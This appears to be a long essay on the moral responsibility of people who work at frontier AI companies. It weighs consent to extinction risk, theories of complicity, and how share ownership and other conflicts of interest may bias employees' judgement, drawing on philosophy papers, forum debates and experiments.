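A reply on LessWrong, *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, argues that neither bar can be general, since hardly anybody would object to helping a company that used AI to help puppies. The bar is supposed to cover companies with a reasonable chance of causing extreme harm, and people disagree about which companies those are. The post concludes that someone violates the bar only if she believes the company is likely to cause such harm. In the comments, the author compares this to a house rule against destroying the host's things, which a guest violates by smashing a glass on purpose but not by dropping one. The author thinks that if only the actual danger mattered, the bar would really be consequentialist. On this view, a critic who thinks an engineer has misjudged the danger should tell her so rather than accuse her of breaking a rule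 that depends on the critic's own beliefs.

One commenter objected that rules exist to coordinate people who disagree and to override a person's own conclusion that breaking them would be fine, so they must apply to people whatever their beliefs and values. The author replied that a single rule can bind everyone and still refer to beliefs, as the rule against lying does.

I think both can be right because they have different beliefs in mind.

 

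Because the rule is a constraint, it binds an engineer even when she thinks it gives the wrong result in her case. But if she thinks the company is harmless, she can accept the rule and still think it doesn't apply to her.

But not every mistaken belief is a good excuse. A man who drives home after six drinks may sincerely believe he is driving well. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013), a paper on people who gamble at others' expense, argues that ignorance doesn't always free us from responsibility, because others can fairly say we should have known what we were doing. An AI engineer has had plenty of warning from the heads of the leading companies and from surveys of her own profession. If she has studied the arguments and found them weak, she may be wrong without being careless, but if she never looked into them because the pay was good, her ignorance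 is her own fault. A better version of the bar would therefore cover what someone believes, or would believe after a reasonable effort to find out.

The paper mainly criticizes people who take risks with nothing of their own at stake. This only partly describes people at AI companies. In a catastrophe, employees would die with everyone else, but if things go well, they will own valuable shares that most people won't have.

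Even the improved bar applies most clearly to people like Evan Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith, who have thought hard about the danger and consider it large, while it exempts a colleague who has honestly concluded that there is none. If everyone obeyed the bar, the companies would employ only people like that colleague. A strict deontologist can accept this, since she never claimed that the bar would have good results, but it is a problem for anyone who supports the bar because they expect it to make the world safer.

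### Risking lives without asking

The most persuasive candidate rule concerns consent. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to open. The driver asks whether to try to jump it. You would obviously say no, because the jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

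Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then about to release GPT-5, and notes three differences. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a catastrophe from AI; the possible benefits and losses are both vastly greater; and the driver at least asks his passengers, while Altman has asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives are at stake. Häggström thinks all three give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. The second is debatable, because a drug that saved millions of lives would be a much better reason to take a risk than five minutes. But the third doesn't depend on how large the benefits are, because even a passenger who would have agreed to the jump can complain if the driver doesn't ask.

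Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with exposing someone to a risk that never materialises. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger, and nothing happens. He has plainly done wrong, but the neighbour is unharmed. Smith, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, discusses the natural explanation, which is that people have a right not to be put at risk as well as a right not to be harmed. Smith calls this the Risk Thesis. If it's true, an AI company may wrong billions of people even if its technology turns out well.

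It is less clear how a company could get everyone's consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but Häggström points out that if every person on Earth could veto a large engineering project, there would be no such projects and most technological progress would stop. He also cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks anything less than a veto shouldn't count as informed consent, because some people could not opt out.

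Häggström therefore gives up on individual consent and asks for collective, democratic consent. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and he says we have nothing like this now. He thinks the companies would need such consent even if their plans succeeded, because success would transform the labour market and much else. This is more practical than a universal veto, but it is unclear whose election would count. Most of the leading companies are American, and about 96% of the world's people can't vote in the United States. Häggström also calls for binding international agreements, which would help, although many of the governments signing them would be unelected.

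### Toasters, sharks and thresholds

The usual objection to a right not to be put at risk is that it would forbid ordinary activities. In Smith's example, a man makes toast in a toaster. Toasters sometimes start fires, so he imposes a tiny risk on his neighbours without asking them. Driving to work imposes a larger risk. If imposing any risk at all violates someone's rights, hardly anything is permissible, which is why philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

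*The Paralysis Argument*, a related paper by the philosophers William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen, concerns the long-run effects of everyday acts, which are large but impossible to foresee. It concludes that people who accept the usual non-consequentialist rules against doing harm would, absurdly, have to do as little as possible. Häggström gives the example of Sarajevo in 1914, where chance meetings and wrong turns helped to start the First World War, so even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a catastrophe.

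*Absolutist AI* (2023), a paper about building AI systems that follow absolute moral rules, points out that a rule forbidding only acts that are certain to kill permits terrible gambles, while a rule forbidding every act that might kill forbids far too much. A rule could instead ignore risks below some threshold, but the paper objects to using the same threshold for every harm, because a small risk of killing one person is clearly better than an equal risk of killing a billion. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic* likewise argues that the acceptable probability of harm falls as the possible damage rises.

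One way to build such a sliding threshold is to count expected deaths, as *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* does for the danger that a physics experiment might destroy the Earth. Most people ignore a 2 in 100 million risk of death, which is about an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. But with eight billion people, the same chance of killing everyone comes to 160 expected deaths. The paper argues that if it would be unacceptable for an experiment to kill 160 people for certain, it is also unacceptable to take this risk. To keep expected deaths below one, the risk would have to be less than 1 in 8 billion, and lower still for anyone who thinks a global catastrophe is worse than the same number of separate deaths.

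Häggström is more cautious about such sums. He calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction equals 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to well-known paradoxes, so he doesn't treat the result as decisive. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, by contrast, has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI, because AI might also save humanity from other dangers. Aaronson calls the highest probability a person would accept their "Faust parameter". Häggström says only that his own is far below the present risk, which he puts at 10% or more.

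He also warns against applying such a limit to one model at a time. If each new model had an independent 2% chance of killing everyone, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

The problem of paralysis therefore defeats a ban on all risk, but it does little to help the AI companies, because their critics don't need to know exactly where the threshold lies between the risk from a toaster and a 10% chance of extinction. The companies' best answer is that the models they have released so far are far less dangerous than that, and METR's reviews of Anthropic broadly support them. Häggström would reply that developers have to prove this before they release a model, and METR did not think Anthropic's report had ruled out misalignment. He sees a precedent in the Manhattan Project, where physicists considered whether the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. They thought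 it very unlikely and wanted more research, but the test went ahead.

An employee's case differs from the company's, even leaving aside how far she shares in its guilt. In the invented example, the safety engineer adds 1 in a million to the risk of catastrophe and removes 3 in a million. If the rule covers only the risk she adds, she must refuse the job, but if it covers her overall effect, she may take it because she makes everyone safer. The second reading seems fairer because the same eight billion people bear the added risk and benefit from the reduction. She isn't sacrificing some people to save others, as Jim would if he shot a captive. An engineer who trains larger models can use this defense only if she believes her company as a whole makes the world safer.

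### May you build it because others will?

Many people at Anthropic do believe that. Mikhail Samin, a campaigner against the AI race, attacked their reasoning in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a long-running LessWrong thread. He wrote that dozens of people who do capabilities work at Anthropic would refuse to do it at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He appealed to ordinary professional ethics, arguing that in any safety-critical field, you don't keep releasing a technology when your own colleagues, including the chief executive, see a double-digit percent chance that it will cause human extinction.

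One person replied by asking about an employee who thinks the chance of doom is 15% if Anthropic builds AGI and 30% if another company does. She might reasonably want Anthropic to build it first, particularly if being at the frontier also helps it influence laws and rivals. The questioner thought some of Anthropic's most influential employees reason like this, though most do not. One answer was that such people should say so publicly and ask the US government to stop everyone, including Anthropic. Another was that the comparison assumes nobody else will build AGI once Anthropic has.

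The risk depends on whether Anthropic's system replaces the rival's. If it does, the risk falls from 30% to 15%. If the rival builds its system anyway and the two risks are independent, the chance of surviving both is 0.85 × 0.7, or 59.5%, so the total risk rises to 40.5%. Building Anthropic's system first might make the rival's safer, but Anthropic's defenders have to explain how.

In the same thread, Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, and Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued at length about rules. Nanda wanted to judge actions by their consequences, especially when extinction was at stake. Pace agreed that consequences are what ultimately matter, but thought people get better results by keeping to firm rules, because they are bad at predicting the effects of breaking them. He suggested that Sam Bankman-Fried might look back on the collapse of FTX and regret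 particular deals, when the simple lesson is not to take customers' deposits. Pace thought "Don't build a doomsday machine" was an equally simple rule.

Nanda replied that a ban on murder works because nearly everyone accepts it, and because the victim lives if you don't kill him. He argued that if Anthropic stopped, someone else might build the technology and everyone might die anyway. Pace answered that if several people are planning to murder Bob, it is still wrong for you to try, even if your attempt is slightly less likely to succeed. He also thought that a company giving up a business worth billions for fear of causing extinction would shock the public and its rivals' staff, so stopping unilaterally might achieve a good deal.

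Bob's case is convincing partly because one more attempt on his life puts him in more danger. If your attempt somehow replaced a deadlier one, it would be less obvious that he should object. Nanda's own example was a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient. Pace pointed out that the surgeon needs the patient's consent. Doctors may operate without consent in an emergency if the patient is unconscious, but humanity is able to respond, and governments can be asked for consent.

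Nanda then proposed an exception to the rule. If a terrible outcome may well happen anyway, and you believe you can make it less likely even after allowing for your own biases and overconfidence, it is acceptable to do things that also add to the risk in other ways. He compared this with nuclear weapons, which he thinks countries should not give up unilaterally. Pace was less sure, and thought it might be right to disarm alone if nuclear winter really threatened humanity's existence. Nanda's exception is reasonable as a principle, but almost everyone at an AI company who worries about extinction could claim it, and they would judge for themselves whether they had allowed for their own biases.

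Pace eventually described two kinds of AI company that he might consider only "morally murky". One would never develop or release frontier capabilities, would bind its employees not to do so elsewhere, and would use its work to make the public aware of the danger. The other would announce loudly that it was building a potential doomsday machine, and would lobby and advertise for the government to shut down the whole industry, itself included. Nanda took this to mean that they agreed in principle and disagreed only about which reasons were good enough. A participant named Ryan explained that the public warning mattered instead as a way of asking for consent, since it gave society a fair chance to refuse. Nanda found this much more reasonable, though he doubted that government decisions always reflect what informed people want.

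At the time, Pace thought no existing company came close to either description. Anthropic has since moved some way towards the second, and Amodei now wants governments to be able to block risky training. But he still opposes a general halt, so he is asking the public to set conditions for the gamble without inviting it to refuse.

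## Does a company's wrongdoing make its employees guilty?

Suppose the critics are right that a frontier AI company wrongs everyone alive by risking their lives. It still isn't obvious that all its employees share the guilt, because their jobs range from training models to ordering office lunches.

People can also do something wrong without deserving blame for it. A bank teller who opens the safe at gunpoint helps the robber, but nobody blames her. *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* (Katz, 2023) describes a shopper who buys a dress from a website that claims to sell fair-trade clothes but secretly gets them from a company that exploits workers. Her money helps the exploiters, but she had no reason to suspect it.

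The teller and the shopper have excuses. Someone with an excuse can admit that her act was bad but deny that she is to blame, while someone with a justification denies that she did wrong. An AI engineer who says her research lowers the risk of extinction is justifying her work, while one who says he had never heard of the risk is offering an excuse, possibly a poor one. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, quoted in CBC Network's *Complicity* (2006), held that ignorance can excuse a person completely, partly or not at all.

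### Answering for what "we" did

The philosopher Christopher Kutz developed his theory of complicity partly from the Allied bombing of Dresden in the Second World War. Any one airman could say that the city would have burned without him. We normally hold people responsible only for harm they made a difference to and could control. By that standard, a large enough group can destroy a city without anyone being responsible.

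Kutz proposes instead that a person answers for a wrong that a group commits together when she intentionally does her part in it, "independently of the actual difference" she makes. If one friend buys the wine and another the cheese, both can say "we had a picnic", and in the same way every airman can say "we bombed Dresden". He doesn't have to want the result. Katz explains that on this theory, an airman who opposes the raid but flies for fear of a dishonourable discharge has still joined in.

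Employees often deny that they take part in their company's wrongdoing. Pauer-Studer discusses two of Kutz's examples in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*. In the first, an engineer designs control modules and has reason to believe that his company puts some of them in land mines. Kutz thinks the engineer's constant dealings with the company make him a participant, even though he may dislike what it does. In the second, Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, researches a technology with likely military uses in a university laboratory that the US Defense Department funds. She says she only works in the lab, but Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

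Pauer-Studer thinks this reply depends too much on psychology, because some people are very good at not thinking about what their work is for. She would ask whether an employee's account of her job fits the rules and aims that make the organisation what it is. A basketball player can commit a foul, but he can't reject the rules and still be a basketball player. A safety researcher at an AI company might say her job is to restrain the company. That is believable if her team can hold back a model, but not if its job is to get every model ready by the release date.

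Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, objects that Kutz holds people responsible for too much. In her example, Manu knows that some workmates want to play rugby in a park, so he clears the pitch by shouting at picnickers, kicking their plates and spitting in their salad. Kutz's wording seems to make the players responsible for the spitting. It would also make an office manager at OpenAI responsible for what executives did when they pressed departing staff to sign secrecy agreements. Kutz could avoid this by holding people responsible only for the group's common project. That narrower theory would still cover most employees, though Lawford-Smith thinks it would no longer cover the consumers she is writing about.

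In Kutz (2000), *Complicitous Accountability*, taking part in a wrong makes a person answerable for it, but not necessarily as guilty as everyone else involved. What others may demand of her, or feel towards her, depends on her relation to the act and its victims.

### Helping someone else do wrong

Chiara Lepora, of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin use a narrower idea in *On complicity and compromise* (2017), where complicity means making a secondary contribution to a wrong that somebody else commits. People who plan a wrong and carry it out together are more than complicit, and each bears full responsibility. Someone whose involvement has no effect on the wrong is less than complicit. They call one such involvement "consorting", or habitually spending time with wrongdoers. An effective altruist who shares a house with an OpenAI researcher is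 probably only consorting.

They judge an accomplice by several factors, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a set of notes on their book, sorts into four groups:

- **Badness.** How bad is the main wrong?
- **Responsibility.** Did she act voluntarily, and did she know that she was contributing and that it was wrong?
- **Contribution.** How essential and central was her part, how close was it to the wrong, can anyone reverse it, and did she help with the planning?
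- **Shared purpose.** How far did she want what the wrongdoer wanted?

An accomplice can deserve blame without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, but not without being responsible for her own part. If B stands for badness, R for responsibility, C for contribution and P for shared purpose, a simple formula that gives both results is

blame = R × (B × C + P)

The teller at gunpoint deserves no blame because R is zero. A getaway driver who cares only about his fee deserves some blame even if P is zero. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the formula makes it easier to see which factor people are arguing about.

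The theory also has an answer to employees who say somebody else would have done their job. Katz imagines ten thousand strangers who each throw a rock at a man. All the rocks hit him at once, and ten would have been enough to kill him. No single thrower makes a difference, but it would be strange to say that none of them helped to kill him. Lepora and Goodin would call each throw "potentially essential", because it might have been one of the ten needed to kill him if most of the others had missed. An easily replaceable engineer may therefore contribute less to the company's wrongdoing than an indispensable one, but she still contributes.

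Lepora and Goodin think an accomplice must justify her part in the wrongdoing, and that sometimes she can. So they don't conclude that she must refuse to take part.

### Four employees

Suppose a pretraining researcher, a safety researcher, a security engineer and an office manager all work voluntarily at a company that recklessly risks human extinction, and all of them know about the danger.

The pretraining researcher is in the worst position under both theories. She helps to build the dangerous model, wants it to be powerful, and does work that is hard to undo once later models depend on it. If she helps to decide what the company trains and then trains it, Lepora and Goodin might count her as one of the people committing the wrong rather than as an accomplice. A junior colleague who only runs the experiments he is given is closer to an accomplice.

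The safety researcher resembles Miriam. If her methods go into each new model, she is helping to build it, and Kutz would count her as a participant even though she works only on safety. Lepora and Goodin would give her a low score for contribution and perhaps none for shared purpose, but a high one for responsibility, since few people understand the danger better. This probably doesn't make her guiltier than a colleague in pretraining who has never thought about the risk. In the invented example of the engineer with two offers, the safety role adds 1 in a million to the risk and an average job adds 5 in a million. If the colleague also adds 5 in a million, and we ignore shared purpose, he would deserve less blame than she does only if his ignorance made him less than a fifth as responsible. That seems unlikely, since he could have learned about the risk in an afternoon.

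She also removes 3 in a million from the risk. That doesn't change how much she contributes to the company's wrong, but it is her defense. Katz gives a case in which such a defense fails. A foundation gives an arts grant to a government that is carrying out ethnic cleansing. Katz considers the foundation complicit, partly because the grant may make the government look more legitimate, and doesn't think helping struggling artists justifies it. A respected safety researcher can similarly make a reckless company look better. But her research, if it works, protects the people the company endangers, whereas the arts grant does nothing for the people the government is killing.

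The security engineer is like a guard who keeps terrorists out of a badly run chemical plant. The guard makes the plant's neighbours safer and does little to cause the leaks they complain about. But the engineer also helps the company keep its lead, so Lepora and Goodin would probably say he makes a small contribution to its wrongdoing. Kutz has more trouble distinguishing him from his colleagues, because he has joined the same company and does work its project needs.

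The theories disagree most about the office manager. Her work is far removed from the models, she has no say in the company's plans, and almost anyone could replace her. Lepora and Goodin would find her barely complicit. On Kutz's theory, she is complicit if she knows what the company is doing and means to help it run. Katz rejects Kutz's approach for customers but accepts that it fits employees, even those of a shop that sells slave-made dresses, though some of them may bear much more responsibility than others. The office manager might protest that she only wanted a salary, but Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would widen Kutz's principle so that knowingly taking part is enough.

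Kutz and Katz can also disagree about someone whose work has no effect. Suppose a researcher spends a year on a training method that could never have worked. Kutz would still hold her responsible for the models her colleagues released, since she was part of the team. Katz would probably call this attempted complicity.

Lepora and Goodin's theory seems the better guide to blame, because it considers what each person does and knows. Kutz is more convincing about who owes the public an explanation. If the gamble went wrong, anyone who had knowingly worked on it would sound hollow saying that the company would have managed without her. Neither theory makes all four equally guilty.

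### Evil or negligent?

In 2025, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI, urged people to state their fears plainly in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. Geoffrey Miller replied with *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working* in AI. He defended stigma as a strategy, but he also wrote that people who do evil things are evil, and that this includes those who do "performative" safety work at AI companies.

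Drake Thomas, a commenter who had said he worked on pretraining at Anthropic as of October 2024, found this unhelpful. He thought most people at AI companies were either principled and trying hard to improve the world, or of unremarkable character with a vague story about doing good. In his view, working at an AI company took less of a moral failing than working at a tobacco company, even though the AI work might do far more harm. He added that the world would be much safer if evil people were the only ones who could end it.

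Miller called this special pleading from an industry insider. He wrote that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year and that superintelligence could kill 8 billion. He thought AI workers felt morally superior to tobacco workers mainly because society had already stigmatised tobacco. He also thought AI workers had less of an excuse, because most had heard the arguments about extinction and their own chief executives had acknowledged the risk.

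Even a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, as many as tobacco kills in a century. But in Lepora and Goodin's terms, this is an argument about badness, and Thomas was talking about responsibility. He agreed that a typical AI job has worse expected consequences than a tobacco job, and that taking the AI job would show worse character in somebody who shared Miller's beliefs. But he didn't think one could judge people by deaths they didn't expect. He wrote that people who promoted communism in the late nineteenth century were not unusually evil.

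Another commenter objected that ignorance doesn't cancel responsibility, and that someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a scam owes something to the customers who lost their money. Thomas conceded that his first version had been sloppy. He thought that it was very reasonable to accuse people at major AI companies of something like negligence or wilful ignorance, and that this was plausibly the main moral failing of many of them, though most people in their place would share it. The commenter replied that most people don't seek out work with so much power over others, and that people who seek it have a duty to make sure they use that power well.

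The objector is right about the duty, since we expect more care from an airline pilot than from a passenger. But failing in that duty is still negligence, so Thomas's description fits such people better than Miller's. Søren Elverlin, another effective altruist, reported an example in 2023. At a party, he met a developer who did capabilities work at Anthropic and put the chance of doom at 50%, but didn't seem to have thought much about safety. One conversation proves little about the company. But if Elverlin understood the developer correctly, "negligent" may be too mild a word for him, because he knew the risk and hadn't tried to find out whether he was adding to it.

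Thomas himself is harder to label. He wrote that he worked on capabilities because he thought this reduced the risk of extinction overall, but that there was about a 25% chance it was a horrible and immensely harmful mistake. He thought the same work at other AI companies was probably quite bad for the world. He can't plead ignorance and doesn't try to. He offers a justification, which is only as good as his case that Anthropic makes the world safer. If he is wrong about that, he can still say he judged honestly, but he did so knowing how much harm he might do.

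A commenter named Ben agreed with Miller that work at AI companies deserves stigma, and he had joined protests outside them. But he wanted to reserve the word "evil" for highly competent people who know what they are and would do terrible harm almost anywhere, such as Sam Bankman-Fried or the fictional Voldemort. He thought some people at the big AI companies might fit this description, but not most. He also worried about false accusations, because calling someone evil means telling others to shun them and take away their power. He thought a false accuser would owe much more than an apology.

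Miller answered that white-collar workers can be as psychopathic as violent criminals, and that ordinary people also get drawn into evil industries such as slave trading and factory farming. The second point supports Ben's position, because it means someone can do terrible work without an unusually bad character, though it is also a good reason to condemn an industry.

Ben had thought of Eichmann as a fairly ordinary man, but another commenter cited historians who now see him as a zealous antisemite, which makes him a poor model for a careless engineer. Someone later suggested two closer comparisons. Thomas Midgley insisted that his leaded petrol was safe even when shown evidence to the contrary, and Edward Teller seemed fascinated by the engineering of ever larger hydrogen bombs. The commenter thought it reasonable to call both men evil. But neither had to want anyone dead, and an AI researcher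 could easily share Midgley's stubbornness or Teller's fascination.

### Criticising a friend's job

If blame depends on what a person knows and intends, outsiders can easily get it wrong. Eevee raised this problem in a March 2023 EA Forum post, *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*. At a party in the San Francisco Bay Area, Eevee had heard someone jokingly criticise a friend for working at a large AI safety organisation that also made AI more capable. Eevee asked effective altruists not to criticise each other's career choices unless asked for feedback, but had no objection to their criticising organisations. Eevee argued that strangers can't see a person's reasons, that unwanted advice annoys people, and that nobody knows which safety strategy will work.

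Many readers thought Eevee was also defending capabilities work. Eevee crossed out some confusing wording and explained that the post was about safety staff at large AI companies. The post still ended with a score of −4 on the forum, while Oliver Habryka's reply arguing against it had 60.

Habryka thought an effective altruist's career should affect their standing in the movement because it was most of what they did for the world. He also thought that safety staff might not have considered the obvious objections, and that safety-washing was easy and common. But he didn't want critics to be unpleasant or to imply that everyone agreed with them. Jeff Kaufman pointed out that Eevee's reasons would apply equally to someone who planned to make bird flu spread between mammals in order to prepare vaccines.

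The commenter Larks agreed with the title but rejected the argument. Larks thought it quite plausible that effective altruists did a lot of good at these companies, and that "selling out" was an unfair description of people who simply disagreed about strategy. But if they were endangering humanity for money, Larks argued, good manners would be no reason to keep quiet, just as people don't wait to be asked before telling a friend not to drive drunk.

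Eevee wanted people to be kind to anyone who was trying in good faith to reduce the risk. The best reply came from a commenter called levin, who said that you often find out whether someone is acting in good faith by politely telling them that you think their work does harm. Their answer can give you a reason to trust them or to be wary. FTX had collapsed only a few months earlier, and levin thought that people with suspicions about the company could have done a great deal of good by confronting its staff.

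So Eevee was right that a stranger can't tell from a job title how much blame someone deserves, but that is a better reason to ask them than to say nothing. Eevee partly agreed in the comments, writing that it was fair to tell safety staff that their approach wouldn't work or that they should consider moving. Eevee still objected to telling them that their employer's name proved they weren't serious about safety.

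### Responsibility without guilt

In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) would rather not argue about guilt. They call AI researchers "implicated subjects", a term from the scholar Michael Rothberg for people who contribute to a harmful system or benefit from it, but didn't start it, don't control it and aren't the direct agents of the harm. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia stress that the term is not an accusation. They want researchers to notice their position in the system and what they could change from it.

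Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia write about AI weapons rather than extinction. AI researchers receive funding, high salaries and status from a field that has worked closely with the US military since the 1960s. Even "basic" research can serve military aims, because the Defense Department has said in its calls for proposals that it wants such projects to build long-term relationships with universities or train students for defence work. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia recommend refusing military money where possible, forming unions, and protesting or blowing the whistle. They cite Google employees who pressed the company not to renew Project Maven, a contract to develop computer vision for military drones. The employees' success was limited, since Google signed a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government and military several years later.

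The idea also suits people who help an AI company without making its decisions. It describes an office manager at Anthropic better than "accomplice" does, and it covers a professor who takes a company's research money but would never work there. It doesn't suit the chief executive, who has far more control, and it may not suit a senior pretraining researcher either. Because it covers so many people, an engineer can't use it to decide whether to take a particular job.

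A company's wrongdoing does give someone who takes a job there a responsibility to act. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia think people's options depend on their power and on what they risk by using it, so they expect different things from a tenured professor and a foreign student who might lose more by protesting. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher who could refuse to approve a release is more to blame for staying silent than an office manager who can only sign a petition.

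## Can people with a stake in the answer judge it fairly?

Joe Carlsmith thinks working at Anthropic may be the best way he can reduce the danger from AI, and Dario Amodei thinks Anthropic makes its rivals more careful. Amodei owns a fortune in the company's shares, and Carlsmith decided to accept shares as part of his pay. A critic of case-by-case weighing can believe both men are sincere and still distrust the method. Estimates of the consequences are so uncertain that people can honestly arrive at whatever answer suits them, and nearly everyone who does the weighing inside a company gains from concluding that working there is justified.

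Even a small bias could lead to the wrong choice. In the invented example, the engineer would wrongly choose the company over the nonprofit if she overestimated the value of her research at the company by a little more than a sixth. Neither she nor anyone else could detect such a small error in an estimate like that.

This makes the employees' opinion weaker evidence, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, since a belief that benefits someone may also be true.

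### What an employee would have to give up

Frontier AI companies pay very well, and they often reward people for staying through the first few years. 80,000 Hours reports that some staff therefore stay on after they think they should leave, a problem it calls "golden handcuffs". It is worse if the money changes what they believe, because they may no longer see that they should leave. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. They wrote about the accountants behind a series of financial scandals, and argued that professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

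Shares may not be the strongest influence on an employee's judgment. In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, another Anthropic employee wrote that the value of their shares hardly affected their decisions. They worried more about the influence of their social circle, a secure and prestigious job, reluctance to hurt people's feelings, and the pleasure of being in the know. A reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee conceded that outsiders had little reason to trust such a self-assessment.

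Past effort can also affect judgment, because someone who has spent ten years learning to build AI systems has to think less of those years if she decides the work is dangerous. Bengio says that for a long time he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that the catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find solutions in time, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could go on doing work he loved. After ChatGPT was released, he found this too hard to keep up.

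People who have changed their minds may exaggerate how foolish they used to be, so his account is not perfect evidence. But he was a university professor when he made this mistake, and he blames love of the work, which giving up shares would not change.

### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the company sold 980 million of them at $83 each. Before that, staff had only occasional opportunities to sell, and one employee wrote in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay that they had not had any. Now staff can check the value of their shares every day. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the price swung by more than $30 in the first three trading sessions, or more than $3 million for someone with 100,000 shares.

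Most Anthropic employees can't cash in yet. *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (MarketWatch, 2026) reports that directors, officers, consultants, and current and former employees other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, and more in batches from 15 December. But *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) explains that many of the 5,300 employees have to wait until spring to sell or give away most of what they own. The founders may have to wait a year. So when Anthropic announced its six-week training delay, eleven days after the listing, most of its staff still had a lot of money tied to the share price.

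The listing will eventually make it easier for employees to use one safeguard, which is to get rid of their shares. They will no longer have to wait for a special opportunity to do so, and anyone who keeps their shares after that will be choosing to keep the conflict of interest.

Employees who give their shares away still have a conflict of interest. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme, which matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. Suppose a longer-serving employee has shares worth $10 million and pledges half. Charities would get $20 million and she would keep $5 million. If a safety decision then lowered the share price by 10%, she would lose $500,000 and her charities would lose $2 million. If she is altruistic, she might find the charities' loss harder to accept than her own.

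Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, or $112 billion at the offer price. They would still keep $28 billion, and Canelakes points out that the pledges are not legally binding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to hold Anthropic to its public purpose. If so, people with a large financial stake can override one of the main checks on the company.

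### The motorcyclist's lawsuit

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments showing how easily a stake can distort a judgement. Students all read the same papers from a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist was claiming $100,000 from a driver. Half played the motorcyclist and half the driver. They earned more if they guessed correctly what a judge had awarded, yet the motorcyclists' guesses were on average about $14,500 higher than the drivers'. Pairs then tried to settle the case, and the further apart their guesses were, the more often they failed.

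In one version, some pairs of students learned which side they were on only after reading the papers. Of these pairs, 6% failed to settle, compared with 28% of those who had known from the start. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that the bias comes from how people evaluate the information, rather than from shading the result after weighing the evidence fairly.

An engineer who studies the arguments about AI risk before she applies to an AI company therefore reads them more like a student who doesn't yet have a side. Carlsmith is in a fairly good position here, because he formed and published his main views on AI before he joined an AI company.

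The students played for a few dollars in a single session. An engineer has far more at stake and far longer to think, which could make her either more biased or more careful. But professionals can be biased too. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that merely being affiliated with an interested party influenced people's judgements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Participants' private judgements matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said.

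People are also biased when they judge rules on conflicts of interest. Carnegie Mellon University describes research in which physicians and financial planners assessed such rules. Both groups were biased when the rules covered their own profession, the planners more so. George Loewenstein, one of the researchers, got the idea when he heard a hospital's staff object to a new policy and wondered whether their objections would seem ridiculous if they were about another field. Staff at AI companies who discuss whether they should own shares are in much the same position as those physicians.

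### Does it help to admit the bias?

Warning people about their bias did little good in the lawsuit experiments. Students who learned about it expected their opponents to be biased but didn't correct their own guesses. Having students list the weaknesses of their own case worked much better, cutting the gap between the two sides' guesses from about $21,800 to $4,700 and the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%. The samples were small, but this is probably the easiest promising remedy for an engineer, who can write the strongest case against taking the job or staying in it.

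Disclosing a conflict of interest can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, students estimated the value of jars of coins they had seen only briefly from a distance, relying on advisers who had looked more closely. Advisers who earned more when the students' estimates were accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the estimates were high suggested about $20, or about $24 if they had to disclose this incentive. The students discounted the disclosed advice, but not enough, and earned less than when they didn't know about the conflict.

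Later experiments by Sah and Loewenstein were more encouraging. When advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest, more of them avoided one if they had to disclose it. Requiring safety staff to publish what shares they own might therefore help by making them reconsider owning any.

Moral reminders have a poor record. In 2012, Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed an honesty declaration at the top rather than the bottom. Several of the same researchers failed to reproduce the result in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after others found evidence of fabricated data. An employee's promise to herself to be objective is unlikely to do much.

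### The argument over Carlsmith's shares

When Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, he promised to arrange his life and finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose their value. He also planned to keep talking to people with other views on AI. But he didn't want to rule out changing his own views, because his new colleagues might sometimes be right.

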